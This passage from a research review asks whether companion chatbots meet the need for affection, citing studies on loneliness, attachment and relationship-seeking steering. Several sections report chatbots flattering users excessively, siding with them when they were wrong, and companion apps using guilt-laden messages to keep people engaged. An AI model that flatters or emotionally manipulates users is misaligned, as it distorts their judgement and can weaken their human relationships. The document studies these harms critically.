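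The premise that affection requires someone who cares is easier to attack. Psychologists who study intimacy emphasize perceived responsiveness, a person's sense that her partner understands and values her. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which feeling understood and validated by a chatbot tended to make people feel closer to it. Perception matters between people too, since a father's love does little to comfort a son who never notices it. Perhaps, then, the perception is enough to meet the need for affection, whatever its source.

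But the unnoticed father shows only that perception is necessary, not that it is sufficient. A student might feel liked because four classmates have lunch with him, without knowing that his parents pay them to do it. If he finds out, he will probably think that they were never his friends, rather than that he has just lost four friends.

Most chatbot users, unlike the student, know what they are talking to, which affects how they respond. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes experiments in which 492 university students exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner online. Telling people the partner was an AI weakened their attachment but still allowed a meaningful interaction, according to Tech Edition's *Study finds emotional bonds with AI can rival human conversation*. The chats were short and followed a fixed script, so they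 can't show what happens over a year. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that an AI's support after a minor slight can seem more effective because people expect so little feeling from it.

Another argument against the premise draws on people's attachments to pets and celebrities. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares several kinds of attachment. In the table below, "yes" means De Freitas considers a feature at least partly typical.

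| | Celebrities | Pets | Other people | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Seems to understand the person's feelings | no | no | yes | yes |
| Available on demand | no | yes | no | yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | no | no | yes | yes |
| Unlikely to judge | no | yes | no | yes |
| Makes the person want to look after it | no | yes | yes | yes |

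AI companions have all of these features, which helps explain why people become so strongly attached to them. But some of the features are only appearances. A chatbot can seem to have an inner life without having one, so the comparison can't show that anyone cares about the user.

A fan may adore a singer for years without the singer ever hearing of her. A chatbot, unlike the singer, answers. Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy*, use the term "pseudo-intimacy" for a bond that feels mutual to the user although the other side has no real concern for her. The chatbot's replies make this bond more absorbing than the fan's and easier to mistake for a mutual one.

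Pets are the better comparison. Meyer thinks a dog can be good for its owner without being a real friend, but the need here is for affection, which is broader than friendship. In the Spanish text, Max-Neef and colleagues list pets, plants and gardens (shortened to "relationships with nature" in the English edition) among the satisfiers of affection. A dog may well care about its owner, but a garden can't, so Max-Neef and colleagues evidently didn't think something has to care in return to help meet the need for affection.

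Gardens give people something to care for, which is one part of affection, but they don't show that a person can be cared for when nobody cares. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a chatbot that doesn't care about the user can't provide another part of affection, being cared about. Such a chatbot may still help her express her emotions or think better of herself, both of which the matrix lists under affection.

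### What close relationships do

Another approach is to ask what people get from close relationships and whether chatbots provide it.

1. People need close relationships because of what those relationships do for them.
2. Anything that does the same things meets the need to the same extent.
3. Chatbots do some of these things and not others.
4. Therefore chatbots meet the need in part.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares bonds with chatbots to close human relationships, using more than fifty years of relationship research. It finds that a bond with a chatbot has some characteristic features of a close relationship. The user and the chatbot influence each other, and they can talk often, over a long period and about many subjects. Chatbots can also respond in ways that people experience as support, which produces feelings of connection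 and opportunities for growth.

But chatbots make only superficial requests of their users. Smith and colleagues conclude that people therefore miss out on the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one, and that chatbots may reinforce undesirable behaviour. Two sisters who share a flat, for example, have to agree who cleans the bathroom, and one may give up a holiday because the other is ill. This is often annoying, but each learns that the other is willing to go to some trouble for her.

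Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, gives a more specific account of what relationships do. It identifies four signs of attachment: a person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, suffers when they are apart, turns to the figure for comfort (a "safe haven"), and draws confidence from the relationship to explore and pursue her own goals (a "secure base").

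De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they rated, but less than losing a pet.

Staying close and suffering when apart show that someone is attached, but people also become attached to partners who treat them badly. Comfort and confidence are better evidence that a relationship does someone good. De Freitas concedes that the evidence is most tentative for confidence, which attachment researchers call the "secure base". This gap matters because a chatbot that gave a shy man the confidence to join a choir would also be helping him find affection elsewhere.

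In *Social Need Fulfillment Model for Human–AI Relationships* (2024), Machia, Corral and Jakubiak also approach these relationships through the social needs they might fulfil. Considering each need separately allows for the possibility that a chatbot meets some but not others. For example, it may comfort a widower at night but be no help when he needs a lift to the eye clinic.

The weak point is the list of functions, which largely decides the result. If the list includes "being loved by someone", a chatbot that doesn't care fails for the same reason as before. If it includes only comfort, encouragement and advice, the chatbot may do well. Research can show which functions protect people's health or keep them from becoming lonely later. But if someone wants to be loved for its own sake, findings about health can't show that she is mistaken.

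Chats can relieve loneliness for a while, but *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?* (2025), a University of British Columbia thesis, suggests that AI companions may be "social junk food", which satisfies people briefly at the cost of long-term fulfilment. One possible reason comes from the evolutionary view, mentioned by Jacobs, that loneliness motivates people to look for company, much as hunger makes them look for food. If a chatbot relieves the feeling without providing company, it may also remove the motive to look for it.

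### Giving affection to something with no needs

Because the matrix lists sharing and taking care of others under affection, there is also an argument about what users can give.

1. Meeting the need for affection includes giving affection as well as getting it.
2. A person can give affection only to something that can be better or worse off because of it.
3. Nothing a user does makes a chatbot better or worse off.
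4. Therefore a chatbot leaves part of the need unmet, however well it treats the user.

Muldoon and Parke (2025) similarly argue in *Cruel companionship* that AI companions have no needs, vulnerabilities or desires of their own, so users can't look after them in a way that meaningfully affects anyone. They write that giving and serving can provide a deep sense of purpose in relationships between people. The premise that care needs a recipient that can benefit from it also explains why gardens, which die if neglected, belong in the matrix and chatbots might not.

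How much this matters depends on the rest of the user's life. A nurse with two small children gives care all day, and at ten at night she may need someone to listen to her. A retired widower may have plenty of sympathetic callers but nobody to look after. No satisfier has to meet every part of a need, but a chatbot that only listens leaves much more of his need unmet than hers.

A chatbot may, however, make the retired man feel that he is looking after someone. According to De Freitas, people have an attachment system, which makes them seek comfort when they are distressed, and a caregiving system, which makes them offer comfort when someone else seems distressed. AI companions can engage both because they write as if they had troubles of their own. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need help. Some apps exploit this with messages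 that appeal to guilt. The retired man might spend his evenings reassuring a companion that describes itself as anxious. He would feel needed although nobody needed him, which would make the chatbot a pseudo-satisfier of the wish to give affection.

De Freitas proposes that chatbots could displace people because users may redirect their care from people to the chatbot. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that chatbots make users want less company or let them avoid the unpredictability of other people. Older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, as may adolescents, whose social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control.

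If this theory is right, making users more attached to a companion, for example by personalising it, should make its displays of distress better at keeping them in the conversation. Guilt and feelings of responsibility should also help explain which users replace people with chatbots, even after accounting for how much comfort each user seeks.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a process that could have the opposite result. People who see a chatbot as having humanlike experiences may think about it much as they think about other people, so kindness to the chatbot could make them kinder to people, and unkindness could make them less kind. If care is more like a habit than a limited budget, an aunt who is caring towards a chatbot may become more caring towards her nephew, rather than having less care left for him.

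Caring for a machine can also lead people to help each other. Jacobs reports that when Sony announced in 2014 that it would end support for its robot dog AIBO, owners began sharing tips on how to look after theirs. Other owners benefited from this advice, though the robots presumably gained nothing from the affection.

### Companionship as a business

The main argument in *Cruel companionship* concerns the companies that sell chatbots. It runs roughly as follows.

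1. A companion app earns more when its users become more attached and stay longer.
2. Loneliness makes people more likely to become dependent on such an app.
3. The company can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness that it promises to relieve.
4. So its product will tend to offer closeness while keeping some users from finding it.

The title adapts "cruel optimism", the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's phrase for pursuing something that promises happiness but hinders it. Muldoon and Parke describe three mechanisms. Constant affirmation leads users to rely on the app to manage their emotions. Power is one-sided, because the user confides and can be hurt, while the developer can change the companion's personality or introduce new charges. Finally, users who replace people with the app stop practising the skills that human relationships require. An app that did all this would be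 at least a pseudo-satisfier, and possibly a violator.

However, an incentive to do harm doesn't prove that harm occurs. A garage could earn more if its customers' cars kept breaking down, but most mechanics still repair them. Muldoon and Parke accept that a company's interests partly coincide with its users' and that not everyone is affected. They also limit their argument to apps marketed for friendship, romance and well-being, because the makers of general-purpose assistants have different incentives. The incentives for companion apps may become stronger. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that these apps earn about three US cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold.

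Changing the owner would remove only some of these objections. If a public health service offered a free companion and judged it by how many friends its users made, the argument about profit would no longer apply, but the companion would still have no needs for a user to care about.

Muldoon and Parke also worry that, because many companions take the form of endlessly accommodating women, users may learn to expect the same of real partners. Those partners may never have used the app, so a label based only on the user's needs would miss any harm to them.

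### Recognition

Jacobs argues that loneliness is both a painful feeling and a sign that something is wrong between a person and others. Drawing on the philosopher Axel Honneth, Jacobs traces it to failures of social recognition, such as when other people overlook someone entirely or value them only as a means to their own ends.

1. Loneliness comes from a lack of proper recognition by others.
2. Recognition is mutual, so only a being with a point of view of its own can give it.
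3. A chatbot has no point of view of its own.
4. Therefore a chatbot can ease the feeling of loneliness but leaves its cause in place.

Jacobs describes the result as "connected, but alone". Suppose a cleaner's colleagues have never learned his name. He lacks participation as well as affection. A chatbot that greets him by name every evening may cheer him up, but it doesn't change his standing at work or his colleagues' behaviour.

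Whether a chatbot can cure loneliness depends on how loneliness is defined. A chatbot might cure it if it is a feeling, but not if it is a lack of recognition by other people, and no experiment could show otherwise. Jacobs accepts that some people find an AI companion so fulfilling that they no longer feel alone, but doubts that this necessarily makes them part of society. Researchers can investigate that doubt more easily than the definition, because they can ask whether anyone at the cleaner's workplace has started to include him.

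Jacobs doesn't reject companion chatbots altogether. Chronically lonely people might use them to practise conversation, and might rely on them temporarily, like a cast. But Jacobs prefers technology that leads people to each other, such as the game Pokémon Go, which has brought some people outside to play with others after years of withdrawal. Temporary use also fits poorly with a subscription business, which earns more when customers stay.

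### Users with no better alternative

Some users have no friends whom a chatbot could lead them to neglect. If an eighty-eight-year-old woman can't leave her flat and has outlived the people she was close to, her alternative to a chatbot is an evening with no one to talk to. Kirk and colleagues note that some users describe companion chatbots as a support that can help prevent suicide, while others describe dependence that resembles an unhealthy human relationship. If a total lack of affection can drive people to self-destruction, as Max-Neef writes, even a poor substitute may be well worth having.

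This is a good reason for her to use the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot meets her need for affection. Similarly, someone a day's journey from the nearest dentist has good reason to take a painkiller, even though it won't treat the rotten tooth.

Muldoon and Parke would ask why she has no alternative. They argue that public support for mental health care and community life has declined, and that companies now sell individuals a private remedy for a shared problem. If a council closed its visiting service because residents could talk to chatbots, the app that helped her this year would contribute to her isolation next year. That would be a strong argument for keeping the service, but it gives her no reason to stop using the chatbot now.

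### The book's example of prostitution

Prostitution is the only pseudo-satisfier of affection that Max-Neef and colleagues list, and they don't explain why they chose it. It is the example closest to paid companionship and offers some clues about what they thought affection required.

Payment alone can't be their reason. Guided tours and sports spectacles usually cost money, yet the book classes both as singular satisfiers of leisure. But payment may matter differently for affection, because bought attention is not a sign of fondness. The book's treatment of gifts fits this reading. A bracelet from a friend can help meet a woman's need for affection, but the same bracelet probably won't if she buys it for herself. Making love also appears in the matrix as a satisfier of affection, and it seems to differ from prostitution mainly in the other person's motive.

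If so, they were applying a stricter criterion than their written definition, which mentions only a false sense of having met the need. A client who wants sex, pays for it and has no illusions about being loved doesn't have that false sense, but a client who convinces himself that the woman he pays is in love with him may. By the written definition, prostitution is a pseudo-satisfier of affection only for the second man.

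The same applies to chatbot users, except that a user may know that her companion has no feelings and still respond as if it did. Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word "alief" for this kind of automatic response, which can conflict with what a person believes. The book doesn't make clear whether such a response would count as a false sense of affection.

The comparison has limits. A sex worker may come to like a regular client, just as a paid nurse may care about a patient. She or he may also suffer violence or coercion. A chatbot user's money goes to a company, and there may be nobody in the conversation who could feel fondness or indifference towards the user. The book's entry also covers only the client's need for affection, although the sex worker may use the income to pay for food and rent.

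Boltvinik's doubt that pseudo-satisfiers always block a need applies here too. A client may also have a loving partner or find one later, and so may a chatbot user. The entry is therefore weak support for calling chatbots pseudo-satisfiers, but it suggests that Max-Neef and colleagues wouldn't have accepted a customer's satisfaction as proof that the need for affection had been met.

### What evidence could settle

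Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could follow users for months to see whether those who comfort a chatbot give more or less care to people. They could also test whether relief from loneliness makes people less likely to ring a friend, and whether users become more dependent on companions optimised for engagement than on similar ones optimised for something else. Babu and colleagues present the harms they fear as testable predictions because most of the evidence they had was short-term or came from a single point in time.

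Whether a chatbot cares about anyone is also a question of fact, but researchers have no agreed way to answer it.

Researchers can't determine from evidence whether the need for affection includes being loved as well as feeling loved. They could survey how many people would mind learning that nobody had cared about them, and interview chatbot users about whether they later regretted their attachment. The answers would be relevant, but a majority could be wrong about what affection requires.

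For many users, the label won't depend on whether affection requires a person who cares. If Marta loses her friends because of the chatbot and becomes lonelier, even people who judge relationships by their functions have reason to object. If it leads her to a neighbourhood group, the people she meets there may care about her, whether or not the chatbot does. The disagreement is hardest to avoid if she feels less lonely for years, keeps the friends she had and changes nothing else. Someone who judges by function could then call the chatbot a singular satisfier, while someone who thinks affection requires a person who cares would call it a pseudo-satisfier, even if they agreed on every measurement.

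## Experiments with companion chatbots

Researchers randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else, to separate the chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, such as Marta settling into her new city. With enough people, the groups should be alike in everything but the activity, so a difference between them at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

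Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid online participants to spend fifteen minutes on one activity. Some talked to a companion chatbot, some texted another participant, some watched YouTube and some did nothing. A fifth group talked to the chatbot after hearing that it was a person, and the researchers kept data only from the 37% who believed this. Everyone rated their loneliness before and afterwards on a 100-point scale.

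| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot and talking to another participant each lowered loneliness by about seven points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell less after watching YouTube, and that drop could be due to chance. People also felt less lonely after using the chatbot than they had predicted, so high expectations don't explain the improvement.

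This doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a person, because with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The groups were small partly because half of the 601 recruits failed a confusing check question, although the results held when the researchers included them. The other participant was also a stranger, and a friend might have helped more.

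In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only answered daily questions about their loneliness. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, and remembered earlier conversations. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Loneliness fell most on the first day and by about the same amount on each of the other six.

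The relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell gradually among the chatbot users, but at least as fast among the people without a chatbot, perhaps because they felt cared for when asked about their feelings each day. De Freitas has since described the benefit as acute rather than durable.

A third experiment, with 1,381 people, compared how three kinds of chatbot affected loneliness. A caring companion lowered it by 8.7 points. An assistant that gave help without emotional replies lowered it by 2.1 points, and a bot that could do only sums, unit conversions and grammar had no effect. On a 100-point scale of how heard people felt, the companion averaged 71, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. Statistically, feeling heard explained much more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did.

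These experiments show that felt satisfaction rises, which answers half of the question about false satisfaction. They can't show whether the need stays unmet, because the second rating came only minutes after the chat. Ratings taken that soon would show the same rise on each of Marta's twenty-eight good evenings.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

Instead of talking to a chatbot, a lonely person could often talk to someone new. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university tested both options with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listens, accepts people's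 feelings and checks in on them. Before the trial and on the fifteenth day, the students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about experiences such as feeling left out.

Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Those who talked to Sam did no better than those who kept a journal, although chatting left them in a less negative mood than writing did. This comes close to the pattern of a pseudo-satisfier but doesn't fully match it, because someone can be in a better mood without believing she has found affection.

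Sam's messages contained more empathy than those of the human partners, but the students responded with less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else, which fits the argument that the need for affection includes giving it. The trial did not test this explanation directly, and there are others, such as that a fellow student can mention where the study group meets. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end, which also improved their chance of meeting the need later.

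De Freitas criticizes the comparison between Sam and the peers because the paired students had met briefly face to face in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A poor memory might explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal, which the students' meeting can't explain.

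Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and they could meet many potential friends at university. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Li (2025) calls the result initial evidence in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a thesis on the same trial. The trial gives no reason to call Sam a violator, since the students who used it did not become lonelier.

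### Longer trials with mixed results

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's social life.

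After one week and again after two, Replika users were more likely than people playing word games to say that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to right then. They averaged about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.5 for the word-game players. By the last day there was no significant difference. This counts against the idea that chatbots remove the motive to look for people, at least over three weeks. But the chats may also have reminded people of what they lacked.

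People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on the questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed a real benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have imagined one. The researchers did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so people who tend to see it that way may also be more inclined to give it credit.

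The lack of an overall effect is weak evidence that Replika does nothing. A trial with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It could miss a benefit or harm half that size.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia et al., 2026) reports the most favourable of the longer trials, a six-week study of students at several institutions. According to De Freitas, a co-author, students with a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students without it, their emotional and general well-being improved, and they felt more connected to their university. If so, the app helped with participation as well as affection, as a synergic satisfier does.

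Loneliness also fell temporarily among the students without the app. On a scale from 3 to 9, their average dropped from 5.60 at the start to 5.16 at the third survey, then rose to 5.40 at the end.

These students had no activity in place of the app. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from having a routine, expecting to improve or feeling that someone was taking an interest. Li compared a chatbot with keeping a journal, and Guingrich and Graziano compared one with playing word games, which controls for some of these effects. Neither trial found that a chatbot reduced loneliness.

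*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano cite the trial as evidence that people can become unusually attached to companion chatbots, but point out that it had no group without a chatbot. The trial can therefore help show which ways of using a chatbot go with better or worse outcomes, but not whether people would have been less lonely without one. Heavy use is also hard to interpret when people choose how long to chat, because loneliness may cause them to chat more.

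### Five levels of relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend, which they call relationship-seeking, and measured the effects on its users. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, tells the user more and more about itself and signals that it is invested in the relationship. It may also claim to have had experiences of its own.

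The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and alter. Like other language models, it turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it chooses the next word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one reply relationship-seeking and the other cool and formal. From these pairs they trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, which they could add to the model's own numbers at one of the middle layers:

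steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the adjustment. Positive values make friendly replies more likely, negative values make distant ones more likely, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Users can talk a model out of written instructions to be warm or formal, so the researchers steered the model instead, although instructions would have been simpler. In one test, simulated users asked the model halfway through a conversation to change its style. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the intended differences and that the replies still made sense.

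The friendlier the researchers made the model, the more often it told users what they wanted to hear. Its average score for such flattery rose from 37% to 89% over a steering range slightly wider than the trial's. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of greater friendliness and more flattery.

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person's level of relationship-seeking in the chatbot, whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

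The main results compare the two friendly levels with the two distant ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Friendly minus distant, in points | Course over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | advantage did not change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | rose in all groups, faster with friendly chatbots |
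| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | fell in all groups, faster with friendly chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | compared at the start and the end only |

People also found the friendly chatbots 5.4 points more likeable, but they got used to the friendly ones and slowly warmed to the distant ones. For most of these measures, the effect was strongest at a level of 0.5, and the friendliest chatbot put some people off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run.

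At the end, participants could finish at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as in the single-session group. But averaged over the levels, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a friendly chatbot than to a distant one. Some may have stayed only to be polite.

### Liking less and wanting more

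Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may stop enjoying slot machines and still feel driven to play them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they were each week that the conversations had ended. They estimated whether each person's scores rose or fell over the month.

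| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Almost a quarter of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. This figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who talked to a cold chatbot about politics.

To isolate the effect of friendliness, they calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to show the bad outcome:

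number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the treatment − share affected without it)

The number was 23, or roughly four extra people in every hundred, both for friendly chatbots compared with distant ones and for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11, or about nine extra people in every hundred, for friendly chatbots that discussed emotional matters compared with distant ones that discussed politics. The combination of a friendly chatbot and emotional conversation is the closest to how people use companion apps.

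"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, because a person counts as affected even if her liking fell and her sadness rose only slightly. Most of the average rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been sorry it was ending rather than craving it. The result is a warning sign in a general population, but it doesn't measure how many people were addicted.

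Four weeks with a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. This is relevant to whether people freely choose to use these products.

### Whether people were better off

Friendly chatbots put people in a slightly better mood than distant ones did, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. To test for lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and contact with other people into an emotional health score and a social health score.

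Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either score. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) on emotional health and 0.04 (± about 0.06) on social health. Unlike the Replika trial, this one was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. It is strong evidence that a friendlier manner adds pleasure and attachment without improving people's lives within a month. It also found no sign that friendliness harmed people's relationships in that time, as it would if the chatbot were a violator.

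The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. However, they did no worse than people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics did a little better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking about feelings with a chatbot may take up time that could be better spent, rather than do direct harm.

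That interpretation depends on the weakest comparison in the study. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of sessions or a single one. They recruited both groups from the same pool, but people who sign up for twenty sessions may differ from people who sign up for one, such as in how much free time they have. The trial also had no group that never used the chatbot, so comparing warm and cold chatbots would not reveal a rise or fall in well-being that all of them caused equally.

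The model is another limitation. Llama-3.1-70B was already far smaller than the leading systems when the trial ran, from April to June 2025, and it is now well behind them. A companion running on a current model might hold people's interest for longer. It is unclear whether it would also do them more good, since liking the chatbot more did not make people healthier in this trial.

Ordinary chatbots have also become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and used another AI model to rate the answers for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The ratings rose by almost one point a year. The typical model from 2025 matched a steering level of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. People who use a general-purpose assistant may therefore get much of the same treatment without choosing a companion app.

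A month with a friendly chatbot also raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about five points out of 100, though most still thought they were not. Part of the case for calling a chatbot a pseudo-satisfier of affection is that users may come to feel that someone cares when no one does. The increase is evidence that repeated use can move beliefs in that direction.

### Flattery and judgement

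Chatbots can also affect how well people understand their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when chatbots take the user's side. They use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with or flattering users excessively.

The researchers first tested eleven leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

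The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
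|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received a flattering reply with people who received a critical one. In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

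People still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many called it objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

A man who treated his brother badly in a quarrel may come away from such a chat more certain that he treated him well. He then feels that he understands the quarrel better but understands it less, so the chatbot is a pseudo-satisfier of his need for understanding. It also threatens his need for affection, since he is less likely to ring his brother and apologise. These findings are some of the clearest experimental evidence that using a chatbot to meet one need can impair the satisfaction of another.

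There are two reasons for caution. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who felt more in the right may sometimes have been correct. The experiments also compared flattery with criticism, without a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism caused part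 of the gap they found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, many involving a questionable decision such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The flattering chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and this difference grew over the weeks. It did not make them feel more understood by other people, and it did not change their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they may be mistaken. Their emotional well-being did not differ from that of people with the neutral or challenging chatbot.

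The flattering chatbot seemed to make people's human relationships less satisfying by comparison. Its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent no less time with others. The gap between how well they felt understood by other people and by the chatbot was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

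A related experiment with 592 people suggests how this may happen. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough.

These results bear on whether a person's chance of meeting the need for affection shrinks over time. That chance depends partly on people's willingness to turn to friends, which seems to weaken before they lose any time with friends. The effects are small, and three weeks is too short to know whether they grow or fade. Social satisfaction was also one of several exploratory measures, so that result needs to be replicated.

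Letting users choose may not help much. When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

### Why the results differ

The trials seem to disagree about whether chatbots reduce loneliness, but they measured it at different times and against different alternatives.

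| Trial | When people reported their loneliness | Alternative to the chatbot | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | minutes after a chat | nothing, or daily questions | lower |
| Li | after two weeks | a journal | no different |
| Li | after two weeks | a fellow student | only the student helped |
| Guingrich and Graziano | weekly for three weeks | word games | no different |
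| Kirk and colleagues | after four weeks | a less friendly chatbot | no different |
| Cachia and colleagues | during and after six weeks | no app | lower |

Timing explains much of the pattern, because a chat can lower loneliness for a while without changing how lonely someone is in general. On this reading, the results of De Freitas and Li are compatible, and Li's finding that Sam improved students' mood supports it.

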